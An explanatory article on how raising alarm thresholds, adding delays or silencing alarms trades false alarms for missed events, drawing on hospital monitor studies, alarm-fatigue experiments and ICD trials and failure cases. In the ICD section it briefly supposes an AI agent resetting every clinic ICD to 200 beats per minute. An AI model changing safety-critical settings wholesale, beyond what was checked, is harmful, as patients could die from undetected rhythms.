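# Retuning alarms to cut false positives: how real warnings get lost, and what safeguards AI agents need

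## What an alarm threshold does, and why people want fewer alarms

An alarm system watches a stream of measurements or events and alerts a person when something looks dangerous. Examples include heart monitors in hospitals, intrusion detectors on computer networks, and pressure and temperature sensors in refineries and power plants. In many of these settings, false alarms far outnumber real ones, and the people who answer them want fewer. So they raise thresholds, add delays, filter out whole classes of alarm, or change who gets the message. *Retuning* is any change to thresholds, delays, filters or recipients that alters which events produce an alarm someone sees.

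Retuning reduces the number of alarms, as intended, but sometimes it also removes a warning that mattered. Because that warning never appeared, people may not notice until after the harm. The *tuner*, meaning whoever or whatever decides on the change, can be a nurse, a plant engineer, a fixed rule, a statistical model or an AI agent (a program built around an AI model that can edit settings by itself). How much an AI agent may safely change depends on what a threshold does to the events on either side of it, and on how much damage the false alarms were doing before the change.

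### From a score to an alarm

A detector gives each item it examines a numerical score and raises an alarm if the score passes a fixed value, called the threshold. Otherwise, it raises no alarm, and usually nobody looks at the item.

Sometimes the score is the raw measurement. A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying, and the monitor sounds when the reading drops below a set limit. For this monitor, a stricter threshold is a lower number, but "raising the threshold" here always means requiring stronger evidence before an alarm. Security detectors usually have to compute the score. One common rule, "impossible travel", compares the places and times of a user's logins. If the same account logs in from Seattle and from Moscow less than two hours apart, someone may have stolen the password, or the user may have a virtual private network, which sends traffic through a distant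 server and makes the user appear to be there.

Harmless events can score as high as real ones, and real ones can score low. When the scores overlap, no threshold cleanly separates the two groups. A *true alarm* is one triggered by a real event of the right kind, and any other alarm is a *false alarm*. A *missed event* is a real event for which no alarm reached anyone able to act.

Four quantities describe how a detector is doing:

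- **Sensitivity** is the share of real events that raise an alarm.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm.
- **Base rate** is how common real events are among everything the detector examines.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are true.

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate belong to the detector and its threshold. Precision depends on the base rate as well:

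precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Many papers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of *alarms* that are false, which is one minus precision. This can be very different from the false positive rate, as the next example shows.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are real. The scores of harmless events follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of real events follow the same curve centred on 3. This detector is pretty good, since a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time.

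With the threshold at 1.5, halfway between the two centres, about 6.7% of the 9,990 harmless events score above it, causing 667 false alarms a day. About 6.7% of the real events score below it, so the system misses about two every three days. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cuts the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm to 0.6%, but increases the share of real events missed to 31%.

| Threshold | Gap between the two centres | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Missed events a day | Precision |
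|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 667 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 1.4% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 62 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 10% |
| 3.5 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 57% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 62 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 13% |

When the threshold moves from 1.5 to 2.5, the team answering the alarms goes from 677 alarms a day to 69, and the share that are real rises from roughly one in 73 to one in ten. Everything the team can count has improved. But missed events have risen from 0.7 to 3.1 a day, and the team can't see that increase because a missed event sets off no alarm. Someone has to discover the break-in or the failing pump by other means.

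Looking through the removed alarms might not help either. The change removed about 605 false alarms and 2.4 true ones a day, or about 250 false alarms for every true one. Anyone who skimmed a few dozen would probably conclude that they were all false.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. At the threshold of 1.5, the false-alarm rate is only 6.7%, yet 98.6% of the alarms are false because there are 999 harmless events for every real one. If real events became ten times as common, precision would rise from 1.4% to about 12% with no change to the detector. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that precision is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. The table shows the same problem, since the team can get a majority of true alarms out of this detector only by missing seven real events in ten.

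Real scores don't follow tidy bell curves, so nobody should apply these figures to an actual hospital or network. The direction of the trade-off still holds, because with the same detector, a higher threshold can never catch an event that a lower one missed. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which a later section covers.

### Improving the detector

In the last row of the table, the threshold is still 2.5, but the centres of the two curves are 4 standard deviations apart. False alarms stay at 62 a day and missed events fall back to 0.7. Better sensors, extra signals or a model that takes in more context can widen the gap, and so can simple routine care. Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, recommend that nurses prepare the skin properly and change electrodes daily, because bad contacts produce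 waveforms that a heart monitor wrongly flags as an abnormal rhythm.

*Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* compares two heart-monitoring systems. For ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, both raised three true alarms, but the conventional monitors also raised six false ones and the new patch-based system raised none. A better detector should cut false alarms like this without losing true ones, but these numbers are far too small to settle anything. In the paper's main result, the new system correctly detected 364 critical events and the conventional monitors detected 12. However, 361 of the 364 were extreme sinus tachycardia, so the gap could partly reflect how each system defined that one alarm.

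Even a better detector needs a threshold. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, trained a model to judge whether alarms from intensive care monitors were true. The first version took in each 60-second recording as a single picture, while a later version split it into six 10-second pieces and followed the change from one to the next. The chance that the model scored a random true alarm above a random false one rose from 0.64 to 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. But at the default cut-off of 0.5, the better model would have removed 65 of 158 true alarms, about four in ten, along with 288 of 340 false ones. Ramachandran reasonably judges this insufficient for use on its own.

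Anyone who proposes to cut alarms should therefore be able to say whether they are improving the detector or only moving the threshold. Either change makes the ward quieter, so the alarm count alone doesn't show which one was made.

### How many alarms are false

Alarm thresholds tend to start out low because designers of safety equipment usually want to minimise missed events, even if alarms then sound at the slightest deviation. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a fail-safe approach. The people on shift have to deal with the extra alarms.

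Jacques and Williams give the figure people quote most often for hospitals: 80–99% of heart-monitor alarms are "false or clinically insignificant", based on studies from 1994 to 2010. The "or" matters because the figure combines two kinds of alarm. A survey of intensive care staff, *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*, separates false alarms, where the measurement is wrong (say, because a nurse is moving the patient), from non-actionable alarms, where the measurement is right but nobody needs to do anything. Its own figure of "up to 99%" includes both.

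The false-alarm rate depends on whether alarms for real but harmless events count as false. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a count of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day in which 70.8% were valid and only 15.3% false. An alarm for a harmless ten-second dip in blood oxygen is true if the monitor is meant to detect dips, but false if it is meant to detect patients in trouble. Two hospitals with identical monitors could therefore correctly report false-alarm rates of 15% and 90%.

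The same problem appears in other forms in more recent data. Clinical annotators labelled each alarm in the recordings that Ramachandran used, and 340 of 498 (68%) were false. The share varied widely by type. Of the 85 alarms for asystole, meaning that the heart has stopped, 73 were false, compared with only 6 of the 62 for an extremely fast heartbeat. A blanket cut would have treated these two types as equally prone to false alarms. However, the recordings come from a 2015 research competition and are weak evidence of the mix on any particular ward today. *From perception to response*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors, describes one system on ordinary wards that sent 972 alerts, of which 878 were technical or system alerts. Two reviewers judged 33 of the other 94 true and 41 false, and couldn't decide about the remaining 20.

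The volume of alarms is less ambiguous. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports averages of between 123 and 157 alarms per bed per day. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months, 85% of them technical. The two busier departments averaged one alarm every 30 seconds. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Because so many alarms are that brief, adding a short delay before each one is tempting.

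### Do people stop answering?

*Alarm fatigue* is the slower or weaker response of people who receive many false or unimportant alarms. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a Brazilian survey of 92 intensive care workers, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians agreed that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response. Staff beliefs are weak evidence for the effect, but psychologists have been testing for it in laboratories for decades as the "cry wolf" effect.

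The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz began this line of research by threatening people with painful electric shocks and then cancelling the shocks. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that each false alarm lowered the credibility of the warning system, and he set out the theory in a 1984 book. People can lose faith in a warning and still act on it, so researchers next measured what people did.

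Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding main task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, depending on the condition. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all or none. Bliss's earlier dissertation on the same 138 students, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), reports that the alarm's urgency and the main task's difficulty also had modest effects on response rates.

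If this held in the 10,000-event example, the case for a higher threshold would look strong. At a threshold of 1.5, staff who answered 1.4% of alarms, matching the precision, would answer about 0.13 real events a day. At 2.5, where precision is 10%, they would answer about 0.7, or five times as many, even though the alarm would miss more than four times as many events. This is a stretch, since the experiment never went below 25% true alarms, but it shows why the harm from false alarms should be weighed together with the harm from misses.

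This argument has a limit, because the higher threshold delivers only 74% as many true alarms as the lower one. Raising the threshold could lead staff to act on more true alarms overall only if they now act on fewer than 74% of those they receive, and only if they then become attentive enough to make up for the lost ones. So before retuning, it would be very useful to know what share of true alarms staff ignore.

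For computer security there is one direct attempt to find out. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, asked 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through computing courses and mailing lists, to play junior analysts and sort impossible-travel alarms into ones to escalate and ones to dismiss. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms. The other saw 7 true and 43 false, or 86% false. After dropping one participant who failed an attention check, they compared the two groups:

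- The median participant escalated 83% of true alarms in the 50% group and 86% in the 86% group. The means pointed the other way (78% and 69%), and the difference was not statistically significant.
- The median precision of the escalations fell from 0.80 to 0.33.
- The median time to finish rose from 13.4 minutes to 18.8, about 40%.

Most of the fall in precision is arithmetic. An analyst who escalates 83% of true alarms and 21% of false ones has a precision of 0.80 when given 25 of each. With the same judgement, the analyst's precision drops to about 0.4 when 7 alarms are true and 43 are false. The share of correct decisions was practically equal in the two groups (75% and 76% on average). The false alarms clearly slowed people down, but there was no clear sign that people missed more true alarms in a session of under an hour with no competing tasks. The results may well be different over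 a twelve-hour shift, or in a stream where 99% of alarms are false.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no help. A second had a perfect automated aid that signalled every failure. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms in the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth had an aid that never raised a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

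People responded to failures in 0.42 seconds on average with the perfect aid, 0.82 with no aid, 0.88 with the aid prone to misses, and 1.91 with the aid prone to false alarms. That last aid caught every failure, yet people took more than twice as long with it as with no aid. They agreed with 93% of its true alarms, so they weren't simply ignoring it. Dixon and colleagues think they were double-checking the gauge each time.

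The experiment also separates two kinds of trust. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is getting on with other work when it doesn't. Misses damaged only reliance, while false alarms damaged both. People whose aid was prone to false alarms kept glancing at the gauge even when the aid was silent, and their joystick work suffered. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), an earlier study of simulated drone flights, had found a clearer separation between the two effects. False alarms made pilots slower to shift their attention to an alert, and misses drew their eyes away from a surveillance task.

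Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses, which is reasonable for this set-up. The students could catch what the miss-prone aid missed because they had the gauge in front of them and the experimenters had told them which kind of error to expect. But nobody in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews an organisation's security alerts, will read 10,000 raw events a day as a backup. And staff who don't know that someone raised a threshold last week will go on assuming that no alarm means no problem.

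People compensate for missed alarms when they know to expect them, but they can't if an alarm becomes less sensitive without their knowledge. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an online experiment in which participants spent points on protection against extreme seasons. They spent less when forecasts were prone to false alarms than when forecasts were accurate. When forecasts were prone to misses, they spent more, whether or not the forecast warned of anything.

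The newest driving experiments point the same way as the older work. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, showed dashcam clips to 46 drivers and found that a beep helped them locate hazards faster, by about 400 milliseconds at best, even though a fifth of the clips in that block had no beep. When they tested 48 new drivers with false beeps mixed in, the benefit vanished, both for drivers whose beeps were right 80% of the time and for those whose beeps were right 50%. But the second experiment also added clips with no hazard, so false alarms weren't the only thing that changed. Song and Wolfe also cite simulator studies in which warnings with more than 20% false alarms still made drivers brake sooner.

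Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reported on a controlled study of road-salting decisions in which 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms. The study found only a moderate drop in people's willingness to follow the advice. Evidence from outside the laboratory is even less clear. A 2015 literature review described by Nautilus found that much of the research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods shows no cry-wolf effect. Roughly three-quarters of tornado warnings are false, yet a 2019 survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States found that residents of areas with many false tornado warnings still took shelter at among the highest rates.

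These results probably don't carry over to an intensive care unit, because a tornado warning is rare and signals a threat to the hearer's own life, while a monitor alarm is one of a hundred or more that day and concerns somebody else. The Swedish emergency departments provide some clinical evidence. Staff there typically took about two minutes to confirm a level 2 alarm, and each additional 4.8 alarms an hour was associated with one more second of delay. They typically confirmed level 1 alarms in 11 seconds, and one more second of delay was associated with an additional 128 alarms an hour. Busy hours bring more alarms and leave fewer staff free to respond, so workload may explain some of even this small effect.

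False alarms waste time in nearly every experiment, and they often reduce trust. Whether they make people miss real events depends on how many there are, how easily people can check them, and what else people have to do.

### Four ways to lose a warning

When a real event goes unanswered, "the alarm failed" can mean several different things:

1. Someone changed the detector's setting, so the event no longer raises an alarm. Switching the alarm off altogether is the extreme version. In a Malawian children's unit, *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* records nurses moving thresholds to very high or very low numbers, or turning alarms off, to stop the beeping.
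2. A delay or a filter held the alarm back. Jacques and Williams cite a study in which lowering the blood-oxygen limit to 88% and adding a 15-second delay cut alarms by more than 80%. The lower limit is a change of setting; the delay swallows short dips and also takes 15 seconds out of the response to a real one.
3. The system sent the alarm to nobody. It may go to a pager that no one carries, or to a screen that no one is watching with the sound off. In one surgical unit, *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* counted 292 alarms out of 6,571 that were active but already silenced.
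4. The alarm arrived and people ignored it. In Carnation, Washington, a dam-failure siren went off falsely eight times in four years. The mayor told Nautilus about driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that "nobody's coming up".

Changing a setting, holding an alarm back and cutting off its recipient all count as retuning. Ignoring an alarm doesn't, and by the definitions above it isn't a missed event either, because the alarm reached someone able to act. Ignored alarms and retuned alarms need opposite remedies. If nurses ignored a true alarm among many false ones, cutting the false ones may save the next patient, but if a new threshold kept the alarm from sounding, cutting alarms caused the loss.

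Ignoring alarms and changing their settings can also reinforce each other. The Malawian nurses did both, for the same reason and on the same ward. An ignored alarm tends to leave a timestamped log entry, while an event that never crossed the threshold leaves no alarm record. The hospital, security and industrial cases below, including deaths linked to hospital alarms, each fall under one or more of these four headings.

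## Hospital monitors and implanted defibrillators

Hospitals have known for years that a silenced or badly set alarm can kill a patient, but nobody has a good count of how often it happens. The main American figures come from *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), by The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function, and five in extra care or a longer stay.

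In 36 of the 98 events, someone had inappropriately turned off the alarm signals. Improper alarm settings contributed to 21 events, alarms that staff couldn't hear in all areas to 25, and a missing or inadequate alarm system to 30. These add up to 112 because an event can have several causes. Retuning played a part in at most 57 events (36 plus 21), and possibly fewer, since "improper settings" could include default limits that nobody had adapted to the patient.

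Hospitals report such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns that its database holds only a small share of them and can't support conclusions about relative frequency or trends. So the figures don't show that turning an alarm off is more dangerous than setting a bad limit. After a death, a switched-off alarm is probably easier to spot and report than a limit that was ten points too low. There is also no record of how often nurses turned alarms off without harm, so the count of 36 can't be converted into a rate. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the US, had 566 reports of alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, but that count has the same problem.

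In January 2010, a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston died after someone had turned off the crisis alarm on the heart monitor. The Boston Globe reported at the time that lower-level warnings still appeared at the nurses' station as the patient's heart slowed, but that the nurses on duty didn't notice them.

The Joint Commission describes another death, in the summer of 2010. A 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury from a fallen tree branch. His heart rate climbed, his blood oxygen fell, and the monitor sounded alarms for both. Staff responded only after an hour, when a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage, and he died several days later. Nobody had retuned the alarms in this case. Unlike the patient in Boston, who needed the crisis alarm turned back on, this man might have been saved by fewer false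 alarms.

### Projects that cut alarms on the ward

In 2014 the Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal, and many hospitals have tried to reduce their alarms. Most of the published projects have not tried to find out whether a new setting kept monitors from sounding an alarm for a patient who was getting worse, which is much harder than counting the alarms the setting removed.

*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the more careful projects, in a Mayo Clinic unit for newborns. The unit's monitors gave a low-priority "yellow" alarm whenever a baby's blood oxygen stayed outside 90–95% for more than 10 seconds. At first, yellow alarms that stopped by themselves came 14 times per patient-hour. Over five rounds of changes, the team widened the limits to 86–97%, doubled the delay to 20 seconds, and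 tried a new sensor. These alarms fell to 5 per patient-hour, and were at 6 later that year, after the unit had gone back to the old sensor.

The team took sensible precautions. They left out babies with heart defects and some other high-risk conditions, and the monitors had a separate red alarm for readings below 80%. They also spent an hour watching what staff did about yellow alarms. Of 131 that stopped by themselves, 128 needed no intervention. However, wider limits and longer delays affect every yellow alarm, including those that would not have stopped by themselves. Half of the 48 alarms that staff silenced by hand needed intervention.

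As a safety check, the team measured how much of the day each baby's oxygen stayed between 90% and 95%. The average was 50% both before and after the changes. This measure would show a general decline in care, but it's too coarse to show a rare emergency. If a baby spent two extra minutes a day at a dangerously low level, the baby's figure would change by at most 0.14 percentage points. The team also surveyed staff, and the share who had witnessed harm from alarm fatigue fell from 9% to 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody searched for babies who had deteriorated without an alarm, and 180 patient-days of data from 40 babies would probably have been too few to find one. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the changes worked "without introducing harm to patients."

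*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes broader changes in a 20-bed transplant and cardiac unit in Texas. The researchers switched off ten alarms by default, including five for particular patterns of extra heartbeats. To compensate, they lowered the alarm threshold for total extra beats per minute from 10 to 6. The total number of alarms fell by about a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient-day.

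One of the ten alarms warns of changes in the ST segment, a part of the heart trace that can reveal a heart attack. Staff were supposed to turn it back on, with a tighter limit, for patients with acute coronary problems. They clearly did so for some patients, because the unit logged more ST alarms after the change than before. But under this plan, these patients' safety depends on staff remembering to do it. Sowan and colleagues measured alarm counts and nurses' attitudes, but not whether staff missed signs that patients were deteriorating. Attitudes barely changed among the 24 nurses who completed both surveys, so the expected gain in trust didn't appear.

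Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, object that hospitals which widen alarm limits lose sensitivity and have no follow-up data on safety. They studied how staff adjust alarms in ordinary practice in five intensive care units in San Francisco, where the default heart rate limits were 50 and 130 beats per minute. Only half of the 337 patients who had heart rate alarms ever had their limits changed. The first change typically came after about 18 hours and moved the upper limit by 5 beats per minute, and it didn't reduce the alarms. For one patient, staff reduced the lower limit from 50 to 48 after two alarms, and 41 more alarms followed over the next 2.6 hours.

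Fidler and colleagues also give an example of a much better adjustment. A patient who arrives with atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers) and a heart rate of 130 to 140 will set off the upper alarm constantly, while the lower alarm, set at 50, doesn't show whether treatment is working. Moving the limits to 100 and 150 would remove many of the alarms, still alert staff if the heart rate rose further, and also tell them when it came down. A tuner who had only the alarm log would have no reason to raise the lower limit, because that decision depends on knowing the patient's diagnosis and the goal of treatment.

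### When an implanted defibrillator gives a shock

None of these projects could compare deaths under the old and new settings. For implanted defibrillators, researchers have done exactly that.

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small device in the chest that monitors the heartbeat, usually through a wire into the heart, and automatically treats dangerous rhythms. Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. It can be brief and harmless, or it can kill. Ventricular fibrillation (VF) is a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping, and the chance of survival drops with every minute without treatment. The device often begins with a painless burst of rapid pacing and gives a high-energy shock if that fails. An ICD responds to a reading with treatment instead of an alarm, and no nurse or doctor checks the reading first.

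*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that two settings matter most. The *rate threshold* is the heart rate above which the device treats. The *detection delay* is how long a fast rhythm must last before treatment starts, which gives the rhythm time to stop by itself. Some manufacturers set the delay in seconds and others in beats, for example 30 fast beats out of the last 40. Many devices also have *discriminators*, rules for recognising fast rhythms that begin in the upper chambers and don't need a shock.

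An *inappropriate shock* is a false alarm in which the defibrillator shocks the patient when there is no dangerous ventricular rhythm. Exercise can cause one by speeding up a healthy heart, and so can electrical noise from a broken wire. Shocks are distressing, and studies have linked them to weaker heart muscle and higher mortality.

### A randomised trial of higher thresholds

The MADIT-RIT trial, which Moss and colleagues published in 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients with new ICDs to one of three sets of settings. These were "primary prevention" patients, meaning that doctors implanted the device because of a high risk of a dangerous rhythm, before one had occurred. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) gives the settings and results:

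| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at 170–199 beats per minute | after 2.5 seconds | none | after 60 seconds |
| Treatment at 200–249 | after 1 second | after 2.5 seconds | after 12 seconds |
| Treatment at 250 and above | after 1 second | after 2.5 seconds | after 2.5 seconds |
| Change in risk of inappropriate treatment | (comparison) | 79% lower | 76% lower |
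| Change in risk of death | (comparison) | 55% lower | 44% lower |
| 95% confidence interval for death | | 15% to 76% lower | 70% lower to 2% higher |

The percentages come from hazard ratios, which compare the risk in two groups at any given moment. The result for deaths in the delayed group just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so it is weaker evidence than the result for the high-rate group. But the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the trial doesn't show that a higher threshold works better than a longer delay.

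*Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) reports only 71 deaths over an average of 1.4 years, 40 of them from heart causes. With three equal groups, the hazard ratios imply roughly 35 deaths with conventional settings, 16 with high-rate and 20 with delayed. The 55% reduction with high-rate settings therefore comes from a difference of about 19 deaths, and the true benefit could be a good deal smaller or larger.

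Much of the treatment that the new settings removed was for real ventricular rhythms. The count for correct pacing was 111 in the conventional group, 38 in the high-rate group and 20 in the delayed group. Yet the groups didn't differ significantly in correct shocks, and fewer patients died with the new settings. Many of the true alarms must have been for rhythms that would have stopped without help. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a 2026 review of wearable defibrillators, likewise notes that a device that ends an episode of VT has not necessarily prevented a death.

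It's still unclear why fewer people died. Ruwald and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate treatment were 2.6 times as likely to die, and those who had received correct shocks 6.3 times as likely. But patients who need shocks tend to be sicker already, so this doesn't show that the shocks killed them. Patients with conventional settings still had twice the risk of death of those with high-rate settings after the analysis adjusted for the treatments they received. The conventional settings seem to have done harm beyond what the treatment records explain, unless chance made the effect look larger than it is.

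The trial counted deaths from every cause, which is a great strength. If a patient died because the device did not treat a rhythm of 190 beats per minute, that death counted against the high-rate group even if nobody identified the cause. The trial was less conclusive about fainting, which can happen when a fast rhythm goes untreated. The rate of fainting was 32% higher in the high-rate group, but the confidence interval ran from 29% lower to 147% higher.

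Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who wrote an editorial published with the trial, as advising doctors to wait until detection is certain. Wilkoff acknowledged that this would mean "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but better survival overall.

### Ten patients whose devices failed to treat them in time

MADIT-RIT used devices from one manufacturer, Boston Scientific, which also funded the trial. Other studies had tested thresholds of 182 to 188 beats per minute on Medtronic devices and 180 on St. Jude Medical devices. In 2015 an international group of experts used this evidence to recommend a lowest threshold between 185 and 200 for primary prevention in devices of all makes. For some makes, this allowed a higher threshold than anyone had tested in a trial.

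*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten cases from four institutions in which a normally working implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) didn't treat ventricular fibrillation (VF) in time. Five patients died. Four survived because someone shocked them with an external defibrillator, and one because the ICD gave a shock after a delay. In nine of the ten cases, the VF hadn't met the programmed detection criteria. In seven of those nine, the detection threshold followed general recommendations, but no published trial supported it for that make of device.

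Part of the problem was how an ICD detects heartbeats. Each beat produces a large electrical spike, followed by a smaller wave as the heart muscle recharges. A device that counted both would measure double the true heart rate and might shock a healthy person. So after each spike the device raises its sensing level, the size a signal must reach to count as a beat, and then gradually lowers it. This works well when spikes are about the same size. In VF they vary greatly, and a small signal that arrives soon after a large one can fall below the raised level.

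In the recordings from the second patient, a 76-year-old man, the large signals measured 5 to 10 millivolts, and most of the missed ones measured 1 to 2. After each spike it sensed, his device set its sensing level to 62.5% of that spike's height (about 3.1 millivolts for a 5-millivolt spike) and held it there for 60 milliseconds before lowering it. The device could sense signals as small as 0.3 millivolts, but only once the level had fallen all the way.

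Each missed signal merges two short gaps between beats into one long gap, so the heart seems to be beating more slowly than it is. If a patient is in VF at 250 beats per minute, the gaps are 240 milliseconds. If the device misses every fourth signal, one gap in three becomes 480 milliseconds, well over the 300 milliseconds that correspond to a threshold of 200 beats per minute. Boston Scientific's devices would still detect the VF because they allow up to 40% long gaps, but Medtronic's would miss it because they allow only 25%. A threshold of 200 is therefore harder to meet on a Medtronic device than on the Boston Scientific devices in the trial.

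The first patient's shock was cancelled by an even narrower margin. He was 66, and his St. Jude device had correctly shocked him out of VF two months earlier. When VF returned, the device detected it and began to charge, but then missed several small signals. It was set to cancel a shock after five gaps between detected signals that were long enough to look like a normal rhythm, and the fifth was 332 milliseconds. Because his threshold was 190 beats per minute, a gap longer than 315 milliseconds could count as normal. At 180, the threshold researchers had tested on St. Jude devices, the cut-off would have been 333 milliseconds, and he would have received the shock. Paramedics restarted his heart 13 minutes after he collapsed, but he died of brain damage.

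The third patient, aged 62, had a Medtronic device with a threshold of 200 beats per minute. His heart raced at roughly 180 to 205 for more than half an hour before the rhythm became VF, and he died in his bedroom. At a threshold of 182, the device would have detected the VT. The only alert it sent during the episode was about a possible fault in its wire.

In another patient, the same type of alert made detection harder. Because it double-counted signals, the device registered a wire fault that didn't exist. Then, in the middle of a cardiac arrest, it automatically raised the number of fast beats required for detection from 18 of 24 to 30 of 40 to guard against false shocks. The patient was in hospital, and staff saved him with two external shocks.

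A lower threshold wouldn't have saved everyone. A 75-year-old man's doctor had made his device more sensitive one month before his cardiac arrest by lowering its threshold to 150 beats per minute. One of the device's discriminators required a sudden jump in heart rate of at least 20% before it would classify a rhythm as VT, and the device measured a jump of 19%. When the rhythm became VF, the device missed some signals, which lowered the measured rate into a range where a second discriminator applied. That discriminator classified the VF as harmless because it was irregular. The man died after a long attempt at resuscitation.

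Doctors had tested eight of the ten devices at implantation, and all eight had detected VF reliably. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapy in paediatric patients for primary vs. secondary prevention* describes a similar death in a young patient. The device had passed its test and ended one episode of VF with a shock, but it did not sense the VF when it returned.

Thøgersen and colleagues concluded that at least four of the ten patients would have received prompt shocks if their thresholds had matched those in trials of their own make of device. Two of the four died. The experts who wrote the general advice had better evidence than most hospitals have for an alarm change, but they mistakenly applied a tested threshold to devices that count heartbeats differently. An AI agent that read MADIT-RIT and set every ICD in a clinic to 200 beats per minute would make the same mistake much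 faster. The *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) has since updated the advice, including its settings for particular manufacturers.

Better detection could also catch some of what a high threshold misses. *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024) describes an Abbott algorithm that checks a second, wider view of the heart's electrical activity when the usual signal may be too weak to count properly. It currently works only on Abbott's devices.

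### Why checks on survivors miss fatal errors

*When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review by staff at the Barts Heart Centre in London, reports that the clinic had adopted a modified version of the expert advice, with shocks from 200 beats per minute. In 2020 its staff looked back at 849 patients with these settings, over an average of 20 months, and found no undetected ventricular arrhythmia. Reassured, they kept the same approach across a clinic of more than 4,000 ICD patients. They later identified six patients who had died unexpectedly without receiving the shocks they needed. They found these cases only by chance, when they downloaded data from the devices after the patients had died.

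The two findings are compatible. If the true rate were six deaths in 4,000 patients, a group of 849 would have about 1.3 such deaths on average, and even a perfect search would have about a 28% chance of finding none. This assumes that follow-up times were similar, but the review doesn't give them for the wider clinic.

The search probably wasn't perfect either, because nobody reads the device after most deaths. In Britain, staff may switch off an ICD before a cremation, but they rarely download its data unless a coroner asks or someone already suspects a problem. The device's memory is also limited, so later signals can overwrite the recording of the fatal episode.

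This also distorts estimates of how well detection algorithms work. According to the Barts review, most validation studies use recordings from patients who survived. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 patients go into VF, and their devices treat 980 and miss 20. Two of the 20 survive because a bystander has a defibrillator. The other 18 die, and nobody reads their devices. The researchers then have 980 successes and two failures, which gives a sensitivity of 99.8%. The true figure is 98%, so the devices miss ten times as many cases as the researchers count.

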